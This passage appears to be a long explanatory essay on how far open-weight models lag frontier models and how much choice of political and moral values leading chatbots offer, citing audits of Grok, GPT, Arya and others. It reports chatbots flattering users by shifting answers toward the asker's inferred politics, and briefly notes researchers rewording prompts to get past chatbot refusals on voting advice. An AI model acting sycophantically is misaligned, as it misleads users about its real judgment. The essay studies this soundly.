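Figures from the autumn of 2026 disagree even about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September, compared with the average of eight earlier in the year. It also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task (in human working time) models can complete. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary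 models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The same Kimi model looks much weaker on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it scores 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. The firm had just rebuilt the index so that labs cannot train on most of the test, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains, and Chinese models slipped slightly on the benchmarks it added. This would be expected if public tests had overstated their ability. But the closed labs had also released stronger models in the meantime, and neither report separates the two effects. There may be little or no lag in some specialised work, since PYMNTS also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

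The best open model in general use is roughly four to seven months behind, and the gap is more likely to be near seven months on hard, long or unfamiliar tasks.

### Whether the weights keep coming

All of these figures depend on someone continuing to publish strong weights. In 2026, most of the companies doing so were Chinese. Among the models RedMonk surveyed that spring, all 17 from China were open to some degree, while 64% of the 42 American ones were closed. So an American group that wanted its own values in a strong model would often have had to start from Chinese weights.

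That supply depends on chips and on access to the frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Zhipu (the company behind the GLM models, also known as Z.ai) then reportedly postponed releases. American labs have also made distillation, which is training a model on another model's output, harder. Many people believe that Chinese labs caught up this way, although several of the labs deny it. Tom's Hardware estimates that if the curbs work, a lag of three to six months could grow to nine.

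Some developers of open models have also kept their strongest models closed. Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025, as open. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 155, without publishing its weights. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. Alibaba's larger Qwen models are available only through its interface, while some smaller ones are free to download.

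Licences also matter, because anyone adapting a model needs permission to use it. MiniMax released M2.5 without restrictions in February 2026, but limited M2.7, released in March, to non-commercial use. A company that wants to sell subscriptions to a chatbot with different politics therefore cannot use M2.7. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The missing information is a smaller obstacle for a group that only wants to fine-tune a model, but makes it harder to find out where the model's existing values came from.

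Governments had not cut off the supply of open models by late 2026. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. New suppliers have also appeared. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released American models that companies can run on their own servers, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes. The supply looks less fragile than it did when a few Chinese firms provided most of it, but any of these companies can stop publishing at any time.

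### From the best open model to a dissenting one

Every figure so far is for the strongest open models, which don't necessarily have dissenting values. The teacher needs a derivative, which can only be made after the model it comes from.

Two releases from 2024 give a sense of the delay between an open model and a modified version of it. The American companies Nous Research and Arcee AI released Hermes 2 Theta 70B two months after Meta published the Llama 3 model it was built on. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Tülu 3 70B four months after its base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Both teams were experienced, but neither was trying to change a model's politics.

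Epoch AI gives no index score for Tülu 3, but its base model scores 125.5. When Meta released that base in July 2024, the best closed model scored 130, a gap of 4.5 points. By the time Tülu 3 came out in November, the best closed model scored 136.7. If Tülu 3 had about the same general ability as its base, it was 11 points behind the frontier at release. It was also about 4 points behind the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.4. So roughly a third of its gap to the frontier came from being a derivative of a weaker open model, and the rest was the gap between the best open and closed models.

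A team that only wanted to change a model's opinions could probably work faster. In the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, nearly all of the shift in opinion on immigration came in the first tenth of the fine-tuning. Collecting good examples, testing the result and finding the money are more likely to be the slow parts. A derivative also doesn't improve when a new base model comes out, so its maker has to start again from each one to keep up.

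Hardware limits can widen the gap for people who run models at home. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each, while a good gaming graphics card holds around 32 gigabytes. Home users therefore need a much smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

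The teacher could avoid this by using a derivative that somebody else hosts, and commercial hosts already serve large open models such as Kimi K2.5. But she would lose the security of having her own copy, since the host could change or drop the model. Fine-tuning a large model and hosting it for a small community also cost money, which gives makers of dissenting models a reason to start from something smaller than the best.

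The best open model trails by four to six months, depending on how Epoch measures the gap, and retraining takes another two to four, so a new hosted derivative would be roughly six to ten months behind. One that runs on a home computer could be more than a year behind. A derivative that its maker no longer updates might be further behind than either.

### Gab's Arya

The lag in months doesn't measure any damage done by the retraining. Fine-tuning can overwrite skills a model already had, especially if the new examples are few or poor. Bhatia and colleagues saw no such loss, but they were not trying to produce a strong ideology.

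*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington research organisation Brookings, reports tests of Arya, a model that the conservative social media company Gab fine-tuned to counter what it sees as the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. In the autumn of 2025 the researchers gave Arya and six other chatbots two political quizzes. These were the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale, and a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked every question three times, each in a fresh chat, and entered the most frequent answer.

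The fine-tuning clearly changed Arya's values. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, was placed in Pew's most right-wing group, and was the most conservative of the seven models on both scales of the Political Compass. When asked in the Pew quiz to rate each party out of 100, most of the other models refused or gave both parties 50, while Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

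It was much less consistent on the details. Its answers to 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%) varied across three attempts, and occasionally all three were different. It also garbled some answers, such as writing "ly agreeStrong" for "Strongly agree".

The test can't establish that training Arya to dissent made it less reliable, though it looks that way. The 42.5% seems to count any difference between answers, so a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" would count as much as a switch to "disagree". Brookings gives no such percentage for the other six chatbots, although it singles Arya out as highly inconsistent. The garbled answers contain the right pieces of text in the wrong order, and faulty software between the model and the screen could cause that as easily as the fine-tuning. Brookings also doesn't name the model that Gab started from. If it was small or old, Arya's inconsistency may come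 from that model, and the same training on a stronger one could have gone better.

The other conservative chatbot in the test, Truth Search from Donald Trump's Truth Social, had the opposite problem. It relies on the commercial answer engine Perplexity, and the researchers saw little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

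## How much choice of values the most capable models offer

Someone who chooses an open model for its dissenting values gives up capability only if no frontier model shares those values. If one shared the teacher's outlook, she could switch to it without that loss. Researchers have compared the values of leading models in several ways, and their findings depend a good deal on what they asked and how.

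### The secular, self-expressive corner

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used two scales that political scientists derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

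Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose a favourite from four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers then sent the same requests to the 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which way each answer leaned.

In every country, people's preferences covered the whole map, with most of them near the middle. The models' answers in English fell almost entirely in the corner that combines secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people scored in the region the models covered. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the teacher's situation, someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want comfort that draws on their faith, while others want a secular reply. If a model never offers the religious reply, users'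 choices among its replies can't show that anyone prefers it.

GPT-4o matched the labels on the hand-picked answers 80 to 91% of the time, so the exact positions are uncertain. But its mistakes alone could produce this pattern only if they were all in the same direction. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

The 21 models included open ones, and they were in the same corner, so an open model that nobody has fine-tuned offers little dissent.

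Results from political questionnaires are similar. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each, and report that 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. The paper's model counts are slightly inconsistent (96.3% is 26 out of 27, and its chart shows 33 models), but the clustering is obvious. Rewording the instructions changed the scores very little.

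Closed models also scored as more culturally progressive than open ones. Sakhawat and colleagues only describe this difference, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training to explain it. They did find a clue in Llama 3, whose raw version is available alongside the instruction-tuned one. The 70-billion-weight model scored -3.12 on a scale of cultural progressivism when raw and +2.81 after tuning. If that is typical, developers add much of the progressive lean late in training, when changing it takes few resources, but two sizes of one model family aren't enough to show that it is.

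A study described by Stanford's business school put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in those of seven.

A model's questionnaire score may be a poor guide to how it does its work, though. Sakhawat and colleagues also had the 26 models label the political bias of 1,063 news articles. The models were worse at recognising far-right articles than far-left ones, but a model's questionnaire score didn't significantly predict its mistakes. The teacher would notice an assistant's politics when she asks for an opinion, but perhaps much less when she asks it to summarise a school policy.

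### Do stronger models grow more alike?

If training pushes all models toward the same answers as they improve, the most capable models will offer less choice over time, whatever any one company wants. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 open and closed models on open-ended requests with no correct answer. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%, depending on the pair. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

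The study has no matching sample of human answers, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from the requests themselves, since many people would also compare time to a river. Two assistants that use the same metaphors can also disagree about moral questions such as abortion.

Two other papers from 2025 looked directly at capability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the paper corrected for accuracy. After that correction, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both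 got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, chance would give about a third. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This makes it less likely that several frontier models will catch each other's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about values, because the questions had right answers, which models naturally move toward as they improve. Nothing similar forces capable models to agree on questions such as immigration policy.

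### Grok against GPT

In October 2026, two leading models gave nearly opposite advice on how to vote in American elections. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked them whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, but this adds little to the first two figures, since models with those shares could agree on 11% at most.

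The local electorate made only a modest difference to the models' picks. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to answer in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while Grok's comes from what it searches for and where it looks. With search on, Musk's social network X appeared in 41% of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. Grok tended to look up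 immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT tended to look up healthcare and abortion.

Thirty races is a small sample, and a refusal doesn't show which candidate Grok would have chosen. But the result suggests that Grok is largely an ordinary model whose conservative lean comes from the particular sources it reads. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of extra text that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If that text tells Grok how to search, SpaceXAI could reverse the lean by editing a page or two.

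Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Musk's company had rewritten Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to tell it to assume that some media information is biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Yet Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by the political scientist Andrew Hall, reports that the Americans who rated models for the Stanford study judged Grok the most left-wing of those released by late summer 2025. Hall ran the study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer.

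The sources a model uses can push its political recommendations in either direction. Stanford FSI describes a study of a Japanese election in which giving a model access to posts on X made it recommend left-wing parties more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on American politics. Some models also retrieved pages from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classified them as ordinary news.

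Most people would not see the disagreement that Convovo measured. The researchers used the interface for software developers. When they asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI said that the test therefore didn't reflect what its users experience. Parikh replied that simple rewording got past the refusals and produced much the same recommendations, and that the underlying preferences would come out in broader conversations about which issues matter.

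### The Washington Post's audit

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers in each category.

| Model | Access | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
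| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | Fine-tuned by Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Closed | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Closed | 7% |

The closed models span the whole table, so frontier models do differ, but mostly in how often they take the left's side. Claude gave both sides in all of its remaining answers, and Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. Only Grok took the right's side with any regularity. Schorr (2026) reports in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* that 40% of Grok's answers took the left's side, 33% took the right's and 27% gave both. Grok argued only from the right on some subjects, including trans rights, where its position matched Musk's, and The Decoder suspects that somebody adjusted it on purpose.

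Surprisingly, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's audit, though it had answered almost every quiz question as a conservative in the Brookings test the previous autumn. Gab may have changed the model in between. The fine-tuning may also have taught Arya to choose conservative answers on quizzes without changing much about how it argues in full written answers. That would be a serious weakness in a dissenting model, since most people don't use an assistant to fill in quizzes.

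A user who wants a fair hearing for both sides can therefore already get one from a frontier model, Gemini. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, and it may be what many conservatives want. It doesn't help someone who wants an assistant that reasons from her own moral starting points.

### Whether Grok is at the frontier

Grok must be a strong model to disprove the idea that dissent is confined to weaker ones. Unlike the makers of most dissenting models, Musk's company trains its models from scratch instead of building on someone else's open weights. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, ahead of the best from OpenAI and Google.

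By the autumn of 2026, the leading closed model was 18 points ahead of the open Kimi K3.1 Pro on the rebuilt index, and that gap matters most for the teacher's purposes. If Grok scored near the top of that range, it would give conservatives something no open model can, but near the bottom it would give them roughly what they could download. First place changes hands often, and xAI has competed for it since 2025, so it is reasonable to count Grok among the frontier models in some months and just behind them in others. In either case, Grok is the frontier's one candidate for a right-leaning assistant, and its lean depends on its settings.

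### Doctors and their dilemmas

Party politics covers only some of the values that matter to the teacher. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to her medical choice. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which two treatments are both medically reasonable but serve different values, and had physicians check them. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, which may prevent harm but overrides his autonomy. Twelve leading models and 25 American physicians chose an option in every case, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each gave to four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice.

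The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did. The average distance between two models' profiles was 0.100, and between two doctors' it was 0.114, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and the open model Kimi K2 were further from the doctors' pooled profile than 95% of individual doctors were. These four models gave autonomy 6 to 13% of the weight, while the doctors gave it 44%. A patient who cares a lot about making her own decisions would do well to avoid them, and she would still have several strong models to choose from.

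This is the best evidence that the most capable models offer a real choice of values, but it has limits. The panel was small, with 25 volunteers mostly from academic hospitals, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The profiles also depend on how physicians label each option. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only half of the models. The four principles are those of mainstream medical ethics. The teacher may want a model that treats a religious duty as a reason in its own right, and a model could weigh them in any proportion without doing that.

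Each model was also very consistent. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes, yet in most cases the models gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Their written explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides but reached the same conclusion each time. Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient uses only one model, so the variety among models does her little good unless she knows to ask for a second opinion.

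### Telling the model who you are

The teacher may not need another model if she can steer her current one toward her values with instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that models can express other values but don't by default. When they asked a model for four answers at once and told it to represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested a simple form of steering, telling the model the asker's politics. They put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open DeepSeek-R1, and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence "As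 a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14 and 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they seem to want to hear, rather than as a large choice of values within a single frontier model. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and when asked to describe the asker, they usually guessed a researcher or pollster. On this account, part of the left lean in the standard audits is also sycophancy, directed at an imagined academic. The models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right for the conservative asker, which is hard to explain if they held firm left-wing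 positions.

This interpretation could be wrong. The correlation is based on six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be taken as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the effect probably comes from models following it as an instruction. Also, a model's account of what the asker wants may not describe what produces its answers.

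An assistant that worked from the teacher's values would often give her the same answer as one that flattered her. Their answers would differ when she is wrong by her own standards. If her faith's teaching on her medical choice is less strict than she believes, the first assistant would tell her so, and the flatterer would confirm her mistake. They would also differ if a colleague with different politics used the same account, because the flatterer would change its answers to suit the colleague. Stating an identity also brings in a stereotype. "Conservative Republican" covers people who would disagree with the teacher about a good deal of theology and probably about her hospital.

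Specific views work better than labels, at least for matching people to parties. In their Japanese study, Miyazaki and Hall described invented voters to five models and asked which party each voter should support. Changing a voter's policy position moved the recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender, region or type of area moved it by 0.5 to 7. The four strongest models available in March 2026 behaved the same way. So the teacher would probably get better results by writing out her views than by giving the model a label for herself.

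A model's answers can also shift toward a user's views without the user asking, though only weakly. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions in their own accounts in the last days before the November midterms, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers shifted toward the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice in any one answer. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a user who never mentions politics gets something close to the default values.

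### A menu, and the rules that limit it

Hall has proposed that AI companies let users pick an ideological lens from a menu. A lens would differ from flattery if the company defined it in advance and kept it the same for every user. Users would know which lens was on and could compare two lenses' answers to the same question, and outsiders could test each lens. The lenses would also come with frontier capability, which no derivative can offer. Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents in the Stanford study did not seem to want a sycophantic AI that kept them in an echo chamber, which is some reason to think people would use such a menu sensibly.

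The company would still choose which lenses to offer. It could leave out the teacher's outlook, include a version that she finds insulting, or withdraw a lens after bad press. A lens might also be as shallow as Arya's conservatism appeared to be in the Post's audit.

For now the main developers offer less choice than this. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. Only OpenAI can change the highest ones, while others are defaults that a business building on the model, or in some cases an ordinary user, can change. By default, the model is meant to take an objective point of view on contested questions and describe the significant positions fairly. A user can ask for the strongest case for one side and can save instructions that apply to every conversation.

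Anthropic's constitution follows a similar plan. By default, Claude should be even-handed, avoid volunteering opinions on divisive political issues, and be able to make the best case for most positions in terms their supporters would recognise. Businesses that build on Claude can change many of these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and can give their users some of that freedom. Claude should also weigh people's "autonomy and right to self-determination" against other goods, as Chandak and colleagues note, with no exact weight fixed for each.

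The teacher therefore has two ways to get a frontier model that takes her faith into account. She can write the instructions herself, or a religious organisation can build an assistant on Claude or GPT and write them for her. Either way, the model's underlying habits of judgment still come from the developer. Chandak and colleagues call it an open question whether a model can adopt a different value profile on demand, and cite work suggesting that training leaves defaults that are hard to override with instructions. Sorensen found that instruction-tuned models are harder to steer toward subjective judgments, which fits with this. Törnberg and Schimmel did find large shifts, but on multiple-choice questions, where they are easiest to produce.

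### Why so few value profiles reach the frontier

The economist Joel Waldfogel studied a similar shortage in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007). He argued that markets can fail minorities when a product costs a lot to develop and people's tastes differ. A seller must cover the fixed cost from the people who want that particular version, so a group gets what it wants only if it is large enough. This limits the argument, common among economists, that markets serve minorities better than votes do because each person can buy what she likes. In American radio, for example, Black and white audiences tend to prefer different formats, and a station costs much the same to run whoever listens. Black listeners had more stations aimed at them, and listened more, in cities with larger Black populations.

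With n people who want a version, a margin of m from each, and a fixed cost of F, someone will make the version only if

$$n \times m \ge F$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model costs $2 billion to develop and each subscriber brings in $100 above running costs before the model is out of date. The developer needs 20 million subscribers to break even. A community of 5 million people who share an outlook would bring in $500 million, which is far too little to develop their own frontier model but plenty to fine-tune an open one for $5 million. Developers would then offer them a fine-tuned open model, which would be less capable than frontier models however much the community cared about having its own.

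The argument explains why there are few frontier developers better than why each offers so few value profiles. Once OpenAI has built a frontier model, a second version with different values costs only the extra fine-tuning, testing and support. By Waldfogel's reasoning, that version should be worth selling to a few million people. The more likely obstacle is the one LeCun described, a large company's worry about offending its other customers. A conservative ChatGPT would have OpenAI's name on everything it wrote. Because the weights are private, outsiders can make such a version only where a developer sells fine-tuning, and then on the developer's terms.

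Waldfogel's argument also predicts that companies will cater to majority tastes, but the audits don't quite support this. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup polls cited by The Decoder. Only 41% of people in Zhang and colleagues' study fell within the models' range. Companies may be catering to their paying customers worldwide, who could differ from the average voter, or the models may have inherited a lean from training text and raters that companies haven't found worth the cost of removing.

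An owner may also pay the fixed cost for his own reasons, as Musk does with Grok. He gave more than $445 million to political groups in the 2026 election cycle, mostly to support Republicans, according to Bloomberg figures reported by IBTimes UK. Rich men have long bought newspapers for similar reasons, and readers who shared their politics benefited. But such an owner provides the values he wants, and Musk does not obviously share the teacher's religious conservatism.

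## Which tasks a weaker model can do well enough

If no owner of a frontier model wants to build the assistant the teacher has in mind, she will have to use a weaker model to get one with her outlook. How much she loses depends on the task. Once a model can proofread a letter to parents well, a far stronger one does it no better. But if she is haggling over a used car and the dealer has an AI too, the price depends on which model haggles better.

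### Threshold tasks, competitive tasks and imposed uses

A threshold task is one for which a certain level of capability is enough and more adds little. A competitive task is one whose result depends on being as capable as whoever is on the other side. Let c be the capability of a person's model, T the level a task needs, and r the capability of the model on the other side. The value of using the model is then roughly

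$$V_{\text{threshold}} = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } c \ge T \\ 0 & \text{if } c < T \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{competitive}} = f(c - r)$$

where v is a fixed amount and f rises with the difference between c and r. Real thresholds are blurrier than this, since a model slightly below the level is usually still some help. What matters is that r appears only in the competitive formula. When frontier models improve, r goes up for anyone whose opponent uses one, while T can stay where it was.

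In imposed uses, the person affected doesn't choose the model. An employer may use a model to screen her job application, or a government office may use one to answer her claim. Her own assistant can help her write the application, but she is still affected by the values and mistakes of somebody else's model.

The teacher's lesson plans are a threshold task, as long as nobody compares them with a stronger model's. Her medical choice is also a threshold task, because she has no opponent. But nobody can say exactly how capable a model it needs, and she may not notice if hers falls short. Her dispute with the school is competitive if the school or its lawyer also uses AI. If the school has an assistant that sorts complaints before a person reads them, part of the dispute is also an imposed use.

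### What the lag costs

For a threshold task, the lag only makes the teacher wait. Suppose a frontier model has just become good enough for something she would do every week for ten years. If a model with her values takes eight months to catch up, as Kimi K2.6 did with GPT-5, she goes without for 35 of the 520 weeks, or 7%. If its makers take another four months to fine-tune it, she goes without for 52 weeks, or 10%. After that, the lag no longer affects her on this task, however far the frontier moves on. She doesn't wait at all for tasks that open models could already do before she wanted them done.

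On a competitive task, someone using a weaker model is behind in all 520 weeks if the gap lasts that long, because her opponent's model also improves every year.

Being behind doesn't mean losing every time. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads the open Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

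$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-92/400}} \approx 0.63$$

If graders compared the two models' work on 100 assignments, they would prefer Fable's about 63 times and Kimi's about 37 times. That is a moderate handicap in a single dispute, but it adds up over many. A derivative built on an older model than Kimi K3 would do worse. The test has the two models work separately on the same assignment, so a direct contest could be either more or less lopsided.

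A threshold can also move. When few job applicants had chatbots, a cover letter without mistakes stood out, and now it hardly does. If the frontier gains g points a year on a capability index, the open model trails it by d points, and the level a task needs rises by h points a year, the open model reaches that level after

$$\text{wait} = \frac{d}{g - h} \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's figures give d = 8 and g of about 14.5. With a fixed threshold (h = 0), the wait is between six and seven months. It grows to 13 months if the threshold rises half as fast as the frontier, and to 26 months if it rises three-quarters as fast. If the threshold rises as fast as the frontier, the wait never ends, and the threshold task has become a competitive one.

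Tests for AI models have become harder at about that rate. Cloutier and colleagues describe how developers moved from school-level word problems to competition mathematics and then to long computer tasks, because the best models were scoring near the maximum on each set of tests. But developers replace a test when it no longer separates their models, so the move to harder tests is weak evidence about whether a worksheet on fractions has to improve.

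Buyers' choices are better evidence of how strong a model they need. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, conducted when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model. Only 46% of the OpenAI customers surveyed used that generation in production, and many kept older models because those "work well enough". TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports similar behaviour among customers of Vercel, a company whose gateway routes developers' requests to many models. In two weeks of September 2026, OpenAI's two strongest models handled 27% of the OpenAI tokens on the gateway, while two of its small, cheap models handled more than twice as many.

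Some buyers want the strongest model immediately. Within two days of arriving on the gateway, GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models there, though it cost twice as much per token as its predecessor. Companies seem to send a few difficult jobs to the best model and the rest to whatever model is good enough.

### What people ask chatbots for

Most chatbot users are individuals, and most of their requests are ordinary. In 2025 OpenAI published a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues of messages that consumers sent to ChatGPT up to July of that year. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

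Later studies show that the mix of uses varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations, depending on the country. Work made up 18.5% in the Indian sample, compared with the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues had reported for the world. Health and wellness was the main personal topic in all four countries. Other prominent topics varied, with religious questions in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria and self-reflection in Brazil. In Australia, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing accounted for 33% of conversations and self-expression for 17%.

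These are mostly threshold tasks, and open models have probably passed the threshold for many of them. The people in OpenAI's study used models weaker than GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 has since matched GPT-5. Someone who was content with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 could do the same things with an open model today.

People only ask a chatbot for what they think it can do, though, so old usage may understate what they would want. Someone who now gives an assistant a year's worth of medical records to read would not have tried it in 2025. The best open model is also stronger than the derivative the teacher would be using.

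### What buyers pay for

Cheap open models were not popular in 2025 with people who pay by the token, which is surprising if so many tasks need only moderate capability. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. From May to September 2025, open models handled 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. They cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions.

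Nagle and Yue also looked for closed models that some open model beat on both price and test score. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67% on the science test, while Alibaba's open Qwen 235B got 75% at about a tenth of the price. Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Moving all such use to the better open model would have cut prices by about 70% on average. After adjusting for price and test scores, they estimated that developers used open models 63 to 88% less than comparable closed ones.

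The two possible explanations for this have opposite implications for the teacher. If the tests miss something that matters in practice, such as reliability or style, then open models are further behind than their scores suggest. If buyers stay with closed models out of habit, the cost of switching, or mistaken beliefs, then open models are better than their popularity suggests. Nagle and Yue list explanations of both kinds but could not measure how much each contributes. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle gives the example of companies that have built a whole system around one closed model and would find it costly to switch. He also mentions a common but mistaken fear that using an open model makes private data public. A company can avoid this by running the model on its own servers.

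In 2026, Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use, and their answers point more toward the practical explanations. The cost of computing infrastructure came first, at 27%, followed by security and compliance at 26% and maintenance at 24%. Inadequate performance and poor documentation tied for last, at 17% each. The teacher would face most of these obstacles only if she ran the model herself.

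Open models' share has risen quickly since then, though the size of the rise depends on whose customers are counted. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 400 American business decision-makers and has a stake in Anthropic.

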